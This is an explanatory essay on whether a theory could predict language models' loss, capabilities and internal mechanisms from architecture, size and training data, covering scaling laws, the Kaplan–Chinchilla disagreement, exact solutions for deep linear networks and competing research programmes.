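# Can a theory predict what language models can do, and how they do it, from their architecture, size and training data?

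## What is to be predicted, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model's developers choose its structure, its size and the text it will learn from, then train it, and largely find out afterwards what it can do. The question is whether a theory could predict the result from those choices alone. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) survey the theory of these models in *Beyond the Black Box* and call it "disproportionately nascent" compared with the engineering.

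A theory that made these predictions would spare people who train models much trial and error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, rather than the final training run, now make up most of the cost of developing a model. Safety evaluators, regulators and others who must foresee what a new model will do could also learn of a dangerous ability before the model exists.

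### How a language model works

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. The adjustable numbers used in this arithmetic are the model's parameters. Some models used in research experiments have a few million parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

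Most current models use some form of the transformer, an architecture dating from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. At each token, the model computes a weight for every earlier token and adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. In "Ana lent Tom her bike and he broke it", attention can carry information about the bike to the position of "it". The second part, a feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum through the stack is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

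Training has two phases. In pretraining, by far the longer phase, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using instructions, human preferences or tasks with a reward for success.

Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by the cross-entropy loss on held-out text (text kept out of training). For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. These losses are averaged over all tokens and measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens.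 Some researchers divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens, so that they can compare models with different vocabularies.

### The design factors, and what they leave out

The inputs to the theory are the design factors: the architecture, the number of parameters, and the amount and mix of training data. The number of parameters and the amount of data together determine the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a transformer that uses all its parameters on every token, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

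This list omits several choices that developers still have to make. The optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. The learning-rate schedule sets how large those changes are at each point in the run. The random seed fixes the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Practitioners call settings such as the learning rate hyperparameters.

Leaving these settings out is a simplification that can mislead. Lourie and colleagues tried many random settings at each of several model sizes. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Smaller models are thus more sensitive to the choice of settings, so when a theorist tests ideas on small, carelessly tuned models, the results may reflect the poor tuning.

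The seed is harder to dismiss, because nobody can meaningfully tune it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) examined fifty pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent within a size, and only two runs, both at 410 million, were outliers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports less consistent results with a recipe it describes as in no way unusual. Of eight runs that differed only in seed, five ended at perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, and the worst had a loss about 0.7 nats above that of the five good runs. Strictly, then, a prediction from the design factors should be a range, with some allowance for runs that fail.

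### Loss, capabilities and mechanisms

Three things about the finished model are worth predicting. The loss is the easiest, since it is a single number that tends to change smoothly. It often falls as a power law, L = aN⁻ᵇ, where N is a factor such as the number of parameters, a is a constant and b is the exponent. Multiplying N by a fixed amount then always multiplies the loss by a fixed amount. Suppose b is 0.1 and the loss (above whatever floor the text itself imposes) is 1 nat at 100 million parameters. It will be 0.79 nats at one billion, 0.63 at ten billion and 0.50 at a hundred billion, so halving it takes about a thousandfold increase in size.

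On ordinary axes, this curve drops steeply, then has a long, nearly flat tail. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, it is a straight line with slope −b, because log L = log a − b log N. A formula of this kind, fitted to measured losses, is called a scaling law. Text is never fully predictable, so the total loss levels off at a floor, and the line bends unless one subtracts that floor first. Many curves that are not power laws also look straight over a short range.

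The second target is capabilities, meaning what the model can do under suitable conditions. A capability differs from a task score, which is the model's result on one benchmark, because a badly worded question can make a model fail at something it is able to do. Some abilities are said to be emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict them.

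A model's average loss is a poor guide to its capabilities, because it covers all tokens and few tokens bear on any given ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from hopeless on these tokens (a loss of 5 nats) to perfect (0 nats). Learning arithmetic has lowered its average loss by only 0.0005 nats.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately produced models with the same loss but different results on later tasks. They generated artificial text from known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they practically reached it. These models filled in masked words rather than predicting the next one. Training past that point still improved results on later tasks, and larger models did better than smaller ones at the same loss. Real text is too complex for models to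 reach the minimum, so the experiment shows that the mismatch is possible but not that it is common.

Evidence from more realistic models is mixed, and the training data explains much of the disagreement. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of models, most taken partway through training. Among models trained on the same data, those with similar loss had closely matched results on other tasks, even when one was Llama, a transformer, and the other was Mamba, whose quite different architecture has no attention. Changing the data substantially shifted the relation between loss and task results. The study measured task results by the loss on the correct answer, which is smoother than the share of questions answered correctly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that average benchmark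 results fall on one curve when plotted against validation loss, across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that open models with equal validation loss differ in task performance. This is roughly what one should expect, because open models come from different makers who use different data.

There are exceptions. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a comparison of very deep models, a new architecture called Keel finished with slightly higher training loss than the conventional design but did better on downstream tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay, an optimizer setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on an unusually large amount of data, the default value of 0.1 gave the lowest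 pretraining loss. A value of 0.3 gave a higher loss but the best average score after further training on reasoning tasks. Equal loss is therefore a fair guide to equal average ability when the data is the same and training stops with pretraining, but the models people use are trained on different data and trained further after pretraining.

The third target is the mechanism behind a given behaviour, meaning the features and circuits that produce it. Two models can behave alike but have different mechanisms. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model encodes in its internal activity. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

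The clearest demonstration comes from *The Clock and the Pizza*, in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 59. Both kinds of network they analysed place the numbers around a circle. Some then add the two angles (the "clock" method), which requires the network to multiply. Others find the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and work out which slice of the circle it lies in (the "pizza" method), which requires only an absolute value. The methods can be told apart because the pizza method makes the network's confidence in the right answer depend on how far apart a and b are. The midpoint of two nearly opposite points falls close to the centre, so it hardly indicates a direction. When the researchers isolated a single circle in a network without working attention, the pizza formula accounted for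 99% of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula for about 75%. Small changes to hyperparameters or starting values could switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of a method side by side.

Chance plays the same part in transformer language models. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, had models work out the final order of some objects after a series of rearrangements. Every model learned one of two methods. One combines neighbouring rearrangements into longer and longer blocks, layer by layer. The other first checks whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out some of the possible orders, and then uses a version of the first method. Which method a model learned was "highly stochastic", although the researchers could steer a model towards either one with an intermediate training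 task. The method sometimes had a large effect on accuracy for long sequences, so two models that look equally able on short problems can differ on long ones, and only knowing their mechanisms would have let us predict this.

How often models differ internally depends partly on how closely one compares them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that networks share a single abstract algorithm for the clock-face task. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of one small model and found "an astonishing degree of universality in the macroscopic structure", though one structure developed differently in two of the four. Van der Wal and colleagues also found similar internal representations of grammar and topic across seeds, but their models agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5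 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A theory might well predict a model's broad layout but not the circuit behind a particular answer.

### Four tests of a prediction

People claim to have predicted all three targets, and the claims vary a great deal in strength. Four tests sort them.

One test of a prediction is whether it fits the models it was built on. Suppose a laboratory has trained ten models of 10 million to 100 million parameters, and someone finds a curve that comes within 0.01 nats of all ten losses. The curve passes this test, but the test is easy to pass because a formula with enough adjustable constants can fit almost anything.

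The extrapolation test is whether the prediction holds for larger or different models. Suppose the laboratory uses its curve to predict a loss of 2.60 nats for a model of ten billion parameters before training it. A measured loss of 2.61 would be impressive, but at 2.75 the curve would fail the test, however well it fitted the first ten models. Lourie and colleagues fitted their law on models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. When they tried only 4 hyperparameter settings per size, they found no visible law. With 64 settings a law appeared but extrapolated weakly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A failed extrapolation may therefore come from badly tuned small models, and one has to rule this out before blaming the theory. Their test model was also only about eight times the size of the largest model they fitted, a much smaller increase than from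 a laboratory experiment to a trillion-parameter model.

A prediction passes the derivation test if it follows from something more basic than the data it fits. For example, a theorist might measure how quickly word frequencies fall off in a body of text, calculate from this alone that the exponent must be 0.08, and publish the number before anyone trains a model on that text. If the exponent then turns out to be 0.08, the theorist has predicted it a priori. A colleague who trains twenty models and reads 0.08 off a graph of the results can't explain the number, and so can't know when it will change.

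The last test is the intervention test, which checks whether changing a factor has the predicted effect. Suppose a theory holds that the share of computer code in the training data drives skill at arithmetic, and predicts that doubling that share will raise the arithmetic score by ten percentage points. A laboratory can test this by doubling the share, keeping everything else the same, retraining the model from scratch and measuring its score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took this approach when they changed the data, the architecture and other settings separately and checked whether the new models still fell on the old line. This kind of experiment is called a controlled study. An observational study instead compares models that other people have already trained. It costs far less, but models with more code in their data may also be larger, newer and better tuned, and the comparison alone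 cannot separate these causes.

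## Choosing what kind of theory to aim for

Researchers have proposed four programmes for developing a theory of language models, which differ in what information they start from and what results would count as success.

### Four candidates

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a theory modelled on physics, which they call learning mechanics. Just as forces move an object through space, gradients (which indicate the small parameter changes that reduce the loss fastest) move a model through the space of possible parameter values during training. Researchers know the exact rules of this movement and can record every step, so Simon and colleagues think the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than missing information.

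They want the theory to be fundamental (derived from the rules of training), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble (explicit about where it stops applying). By "comprehensive" they mean that one theory should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final parameters. It would predict averages such as the loss, not individual parameters.

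They cite five kinds of result as evidence that such a theory is coming. Theorists have solved some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become simpler in a limit, such as infinite width. Some overall quantities follow simple empirical laws. Theorists can separate and explain the effects of some hyperparameters. Finally, networks built and trained differently often behave alike.

One of the empirical laws, which concerns sharpness, gives an idea of what a successful theory would look like. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. When researchers train a typical network on all its data at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, that factor is −1.5,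 so each step lands on the other side of the bottom, one and a half times as far away. The oscillation grows whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 in this example. In a real network, the growing oscillation pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, so training does not diverge. Calculations based on this explanation closely match the measured path of the parameters. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises to begin with, and the theory is less complete for the small batches and adaptive optimizers that developers use for language models.

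In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) propose starting with what models do. They imagine a new model, the Newformer, that beats transformers on most benchmarks but has no attention. It costs too much for anyone to train again, and smaller versions behave differently. Methods that examine attention would be useless on it, just as methods for examining the gates of older recurrent networks became useless when transformers arrived. Researchers could still ask whether the Newformer repeats itself, copies from its input or does worse when the input contains spelling mistakes.

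Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input. A good rule is short and gives a lot of information about the output. Suppose a model gets stuck repeating itself on half of all prompts, and a rule predicts perfectly which ones. That rule gives one bit per output, while a paragraph of text may contain several hundred bits. A full account of the model would need many such rules, and the aim is to find a few that apply across many tasks.

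Benchmarks cannot identify a model's behaviours, because a score does not show how the model got its answers. Researchers looked at the outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and learned that it would summarise an article followed by "TL;DR". They tested this pattern on benchmarks only afterwards. Knowing the behaviour can then guide the search for its cause. After people noticed that transformers could copy unfamiliar names from earlier in a text, others found attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that do the copying, and later found induction heads, which continue more abstract patterns. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) similarly argues for studying how models respond to prompts, to complement the study of their internals.

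Cataloguing a model's behaviour can't forecast it, because somebody has to train the model first. The Newformer story also assumes that small versions of the model are uninformative, which rules out forecasting from them, the main method available.

Reverse-engineering, or mechanistic interpretability, also starts from a trained model but looks for the features and circuits inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its aim as a causal explanation of the model and assess an explanation by how well it fits that model. This requires more than matching the outputs, since a "clock" explanation of one of Zhong and colleagues' "pizza" networks would give correct sums but describe the wrong algorithm. Simon and colleagues compare this field to biology and their own to physics. They hope that a theory of training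 could establish when interpretability's working assumptions hold, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations.

The oldest candidate is classical statistical learning theory, which asks how much data a learner needs before good results on the training data guarantee good results on new data. The simplest guarantee covers a finite collection of H possible models and n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rates on old and new data differ, for every model in the collection, by at most

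√[(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

One billion parameters stored in 16 bits each allow 2 to the power of 16 billion possible models, so ln H is about 11 billion. With 20 million training documents of 1,000 tokens each, the formula limits the difference to about 17. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. The limit would be about 0.53 even if all 20 billion tokens were independent examples, which they are not.

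The guarantee is so weak because it has to hold for the worst model in the collection and for any source of data. The formula is the same for a transformer as for any other network with the same number of parameters, and the same for English as for random symbols. Later bounds use measurements of the data or the trained model and can be tighter, but Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, that a valid bound may still be numerically loose for models able to fit their training data perfectly. The theory also concentrates on the gap between training loss and loss on unseen text. This gap matters less if a model reads each document only once, because its loss on every new batch is already a loss on unseen text. Developers want to know how low that loss will go.

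### Where the candidates answer different questions

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a philosophy-of-science paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, helps to sort these programmes. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* classifies explanations along four axes: level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization. Applied to the four candidates, the axes give roughly this picture:

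| Programme | Level | Mode of analysis | Time covered | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning mechanics | Averages over many parameters or examples | Calculation checked by experiment | The course of training | Broad families of networks |
| Catalogue of behaviour | Outputs | Observation and short predictive rules | After training | One model, then others with the same kind of output |
| Reverse-engineering | Features and circuits | Experiments on internal components | Mostly after training | Often one model |
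| Statistical learning theory | Collections of possible models | Proof | Before and after training | Every model in the collection |

In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, shows how these approaches differ. A specialist in learning mechanics would ask when in training this ability forms and how the timing depends on the data. Someone cataloguing behaviour would ask which kinds of pattern the model picks up and where it fails. Someone reverse-engineering the model might identify the induction heads responsible, and a statistical learning theorist might ask how many examples guarantee a given accuracy. A correct and complete answer to one of these questions need not answer the others.

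Learning mechanics is the right programme to aim for if the goal is to predict from the design factors. Statistical learning theory also takes size and the amount of data as inputs, but its guarantees are too loose to use as forecasts. Learning mechanics is not enough by itself, however, because no equation of training contains a quantity for an ability such as summarising a contract. Someone also has to describe the ability in measurable terms and, to predict mechanisms, say which circuits are worth predicting.

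### A case where the theory is complete

*Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes a "gold standard" for understanding deep learning, an exact solution for how the errors on training data and new data change over time, for any network depth and data structure. No realistic network has such a solution, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found one for the training of deep linear networks. A deep linear network with two layers only multiplies its input by one table of numbers and then by another.

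The solution starts by splitting the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent patterns, or modes. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, one mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Each mode's strength, s, depends on the data. The amount of a mode that the network has learned, u, grows from near zero to s.

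In a two-layer network, u is the product of a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

Here t is time and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and u = a² grows according to

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

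Growth is slow at first because u is small: neither layer can learn much until the other carries some of the signal. It speeds up, then slows again as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

The table follows two modes with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001. The last column gives the remaining squared error, ½[(4 − u₁)² + (1 − u₂)²], where u₁ and u₂ are the values of u for the first and second modes.

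| Time (in units of τ) | Strong mode (s = 4) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The network learns half of the strong mode by 1.04τ and half of the weak one by 3.45τ. When the strong mode is 99% complete, at 1.61τ, the weak mode has reached only 2.4% of its final value. The time to learn half of a mode is (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1), so a smaller starting value u₀ lengthens both times and brings their ratio closer to 4. Someone tracking only the weak mode would see almost no change for a long time and then rapid improvement, even though the training procedure never changed.

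This passes the derivation test, because the learning times follow from the data and the starting weights without fitting to a training curve. It also predicts the effect of intervening on the data. Doubling the weak mode's strength would cut its time to the halfway point from 3.45τ to 1.90τ.

The solution requires many assumptions. The inputs must be uncorrelated with one another and equally variable, the starting weights must line up with the modes so that the modes do not interfere, and the training steps must be extremely small. A more serious limitation is that the extra layer changes how the network learns but not what it can represent, because multiplying by two tables in a row is equivalent to multiplying by one. This network could therefore never learn the remainder sums that Zhong and colleagues used. It also lacks attention, and the solution depends only on the correlations between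 inputs and outputs in the data, which are far too little for language. Simon and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but Saxe and colleagues expected the match with nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

### Reasons to doubt that a theory will come

Many researchers think that theory will never extend from this linear network to a chatbot, or that trying to extend it would waste time. Simon and colleagues reply to five arguments for these views.

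Some sceptics point out that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that there are now many more phenomena to measure and many more people to study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This answer shows that past failure does not prove the task impossible, but it is weak evidence that the task will succeed, because people could say much the same after another twenty years of failure. A growing list of quantities that theorists had calculated before anyone measured them would be better evidence. Theorists have not yet done this for the exponents of scaling laws in realistic models.

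Another objection is that theorists only understand systems that are far too primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues largely accept this and expect building up to language models to take a long time. Meanwhile, they say, "local theories" of small parts of the system are already useful. Their best example is a rule for scaling hyperparameters with a network's width, which lets developers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one. This is a real success for theory, but the rule only helps developers train a model and doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. They also list scaling laws, which are weaker support because researchers fitted them to data before anyone could derive them. The objection therefore still applies to theories of capabilities and mechanisms.

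A third group of critics argues that a theory of parameters is too detailed to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that we can study a model at the level of physics, biology or psychology, and that mechanistic interpretability, the biology, can connect the physics to the psychology. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach from cognitive science, separating a system's function, the solutions it finds and how its weights and units carry them out. Having several levels does not by itself make one predictable from another. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of water, whose collective behaviour is hard to predict from a single molecule. Yet physicists can predict waves using quantities such as pressure and density, which average over many molecules. A theory of capabilities needs similar averages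 for predicting skills, and nobody has found them. So the critics are right about theories that track individual parameters, but they have not shown that a coarser theory is impossible.

Simon and colleagues say that we need both a theory of deep learning and a theory of data, and they include the structure of natural data among their open problems. Others argue that we need a theory of data instead. The linear network supports their emphasis on data, because the strengths 4 and 1 came entirely from the data and the theory could not make predictions without them. No one knows the full set of corresponding strengths for language. But even a perfect theory of the data could not have predicted whether one of Zhong and colleagues' networks would learn the clock or the pizza method, since a small change in starting values could decide it. We therefore need both theories, although the theory of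 data is probably further from completion.

The last argument is that AI will understand itself before we do, so human effort is pointless. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem in isolation, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. Park (2026) describes a relevant case in *Automation Without Understanding*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and translated it into a form other mathematicians could use. The case supports both sides, because the model made the discovery but people still had to do a lot of work before the field could absorb it. The least secure part of the reply is the forecast that experts will remain involved,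 since it depends on how quickly AI improves. The need for oversight is a good reason to want a theory that humans can follow, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get one. The argument is also only about who will find the theory, and a correct theory found by an AI would still answer the question.

### Can anyone test the scaling hypothesis?

Developers often rely on the idea that larger models trained on more data will be more capable, which is much simpler than any of these theories. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) divides this idea into two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law with training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Many supporters infer the strong claim from the weak one by arguing that a model can predict text very well only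 if it has learned about the processes in the world that produced the text.

The weak hypothesis is easy to test. If developers use ten times as much compute and the loss stops falling, the hypothesis is false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting because people care about loss only as a sign of ability. This seems too harsh, since they themselves describe how engineers use scaling laws to choose a model's size and amount of data before an expensive run. Loss is also a fair guide to average ability among models pretrained on similar data. But it is a poor guide to any particular ability, so their complaint holds for the abilities that evaluators worry about most.

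They argue that the strong hypothesis is not falsifiable in its current form, because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. Suppose someone predicts that a model with ten times the compute will gain some surprising new ability. If it does, the prediction looks correct, and if it doesn't, the predictor can say the ability needs a still larger model. Cognitive scientists also call some human abilities emergent, but they start with abilities people are known to have and try to explain how simpler processes produce them. Supporters of scaling instead predict that surprising abilities will appear, without specifying what they will be.

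This criticism is sound, but it applies to a vague claim, not to every forecast about abilities. A laboratory could predict that a model will multiply four-digit numbers with less than 20% accuracy after 10²⁴ training operations and more than 80% after 10²⁵, and a test could prove that prediction wrong. To justify such a forecast, the laboratory would need to know why the ability should appear at that point, but Park writes that no systematic mathematical theory yet predicts which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale.

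## Predicting the loss from size and amount of data

Developers already forecast the loss of large models before training them. They train a grid of small models that differ in the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, and record each model's loss. They then choose a formula that gives the loss in terms of N and D, and fit its constants to the recorded losses. To predict the large model's loss, they put its N and D into the formula. They can also use the formula to find the N and D that should give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget.

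### Two formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only its size held a model back, its loss followed L = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N₀ is 8.8 × 10¹³, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. When only the data held it back, the loss followed L = (D₀/D)^0.095, where D₀ is 5.4 × 10¹³. Writing p and q for the two exponents, they combined these laws as

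L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(p/q) + D₀/D]^q.

With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to the size law. The formula includes no minimum loss above zero, so the predicted loss approaches zero as N and D grow, although Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a different formula:

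L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that an ideal predictor of the text would still have. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss of a transformer with only N parameters, however well it is trained. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

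The team, at DeepMind, then trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier and much larger model. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.052 |
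| Data term | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by 0.03 nats, but its smaller amount of training data raises it by 0.09. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute explains little of the gap, since using the extra compute to train Gopher on more data would have lowered its predicted loss by only about 0.01.

Chinchilla did outperform Gopher. It predicted every part of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, more accurately, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team also changed the optimizer and, slightly, the vocabulary. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the test material.

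### Splitting a compute budget

Training compute, C, is about 6ND, so a developer who chooses N has also chosen D = C/6N. Substituting this into the formula gives

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where these changes cancel, which calculus puts at

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so Gopher had too many parameters and too little data. Solving for N and D gives

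N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, and the best number of tokens per parameter stays the same. Otherwise, this ratio is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. With the 2022 constants, it rises by about 25% for every tenfold increase in compute.

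Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data in two ways that do not need the formula. In the first, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to find the best size. The best N grew as C^0.50 by the first method and C^0.49 by the second, compared with C^0.46 from the formula. All three imply that a developer with 100 times the compute should use roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best N grew as C^0.73, which implies 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data.

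### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their different result to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the learning rate over one long, fixed period. Models measured partway through had not yet trained at a low rate, so short training looked worse than it was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They started from a close imitation of the 2020 experiment and corrected it step by step. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

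| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 experiment | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which distorts any trend across model sizes. Warmup, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from a low value, lasted so long in the 2020 experiment that small models had to train past their ideal stopping point to complete it. This made small models seem to need a lot of data, so the amount needed seemed to grow only slowly with compute. Learning rate decay, the suspected cause, made little difference.

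Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of their counts. These parameters turn tokens into vectors and make up a large share of a very small model. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to calculate losses for models as small as those in the 2020 study. When they counted parameters as that study did, the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

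Porian and colleagues found a smaller effect from counting, probably in part because their smallest model had 5 million parameters, while Pearce and Song simulated models with fewer than a thousand. Both studies support the 2022 split over the 2020 one. A good fit can also mislead. In the imitation of the 2020 experiment, a straight line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than in the corrected experiment, yet its exponent was far too high. The errors changed smoothly with size, so they changed the line's slope without scattering the points around it.

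The two laws also give different exponents for how quickly loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.05, and the 2022 constants imply about 0.15. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that the smaller number describes the total loss and the larger one only the part above the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.69 and ten times the compute multiplies the rest of the loss by 0.70. A loss of 3 then falls to 2.61, which gives an exponent of 0.06 for the total loss, and a loss of 2 falls to 1.91, which gives 0.02. Researchers who leave out the floor will therefore get an exponent that depends on which models they measured.

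### The mistake in the 2022 fit

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted did not quite agree with their other two methods. They also reported a suspiciously narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while the original team probably had fewer than 500.

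Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered the data for 245 runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They dropped five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the same formula to the rest. The fitted constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

They found two reasons for the difference. First, the original program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. The averages were so small that the search for the best constants stopped early. One of the original team's lead authors later confirmed this. Second, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

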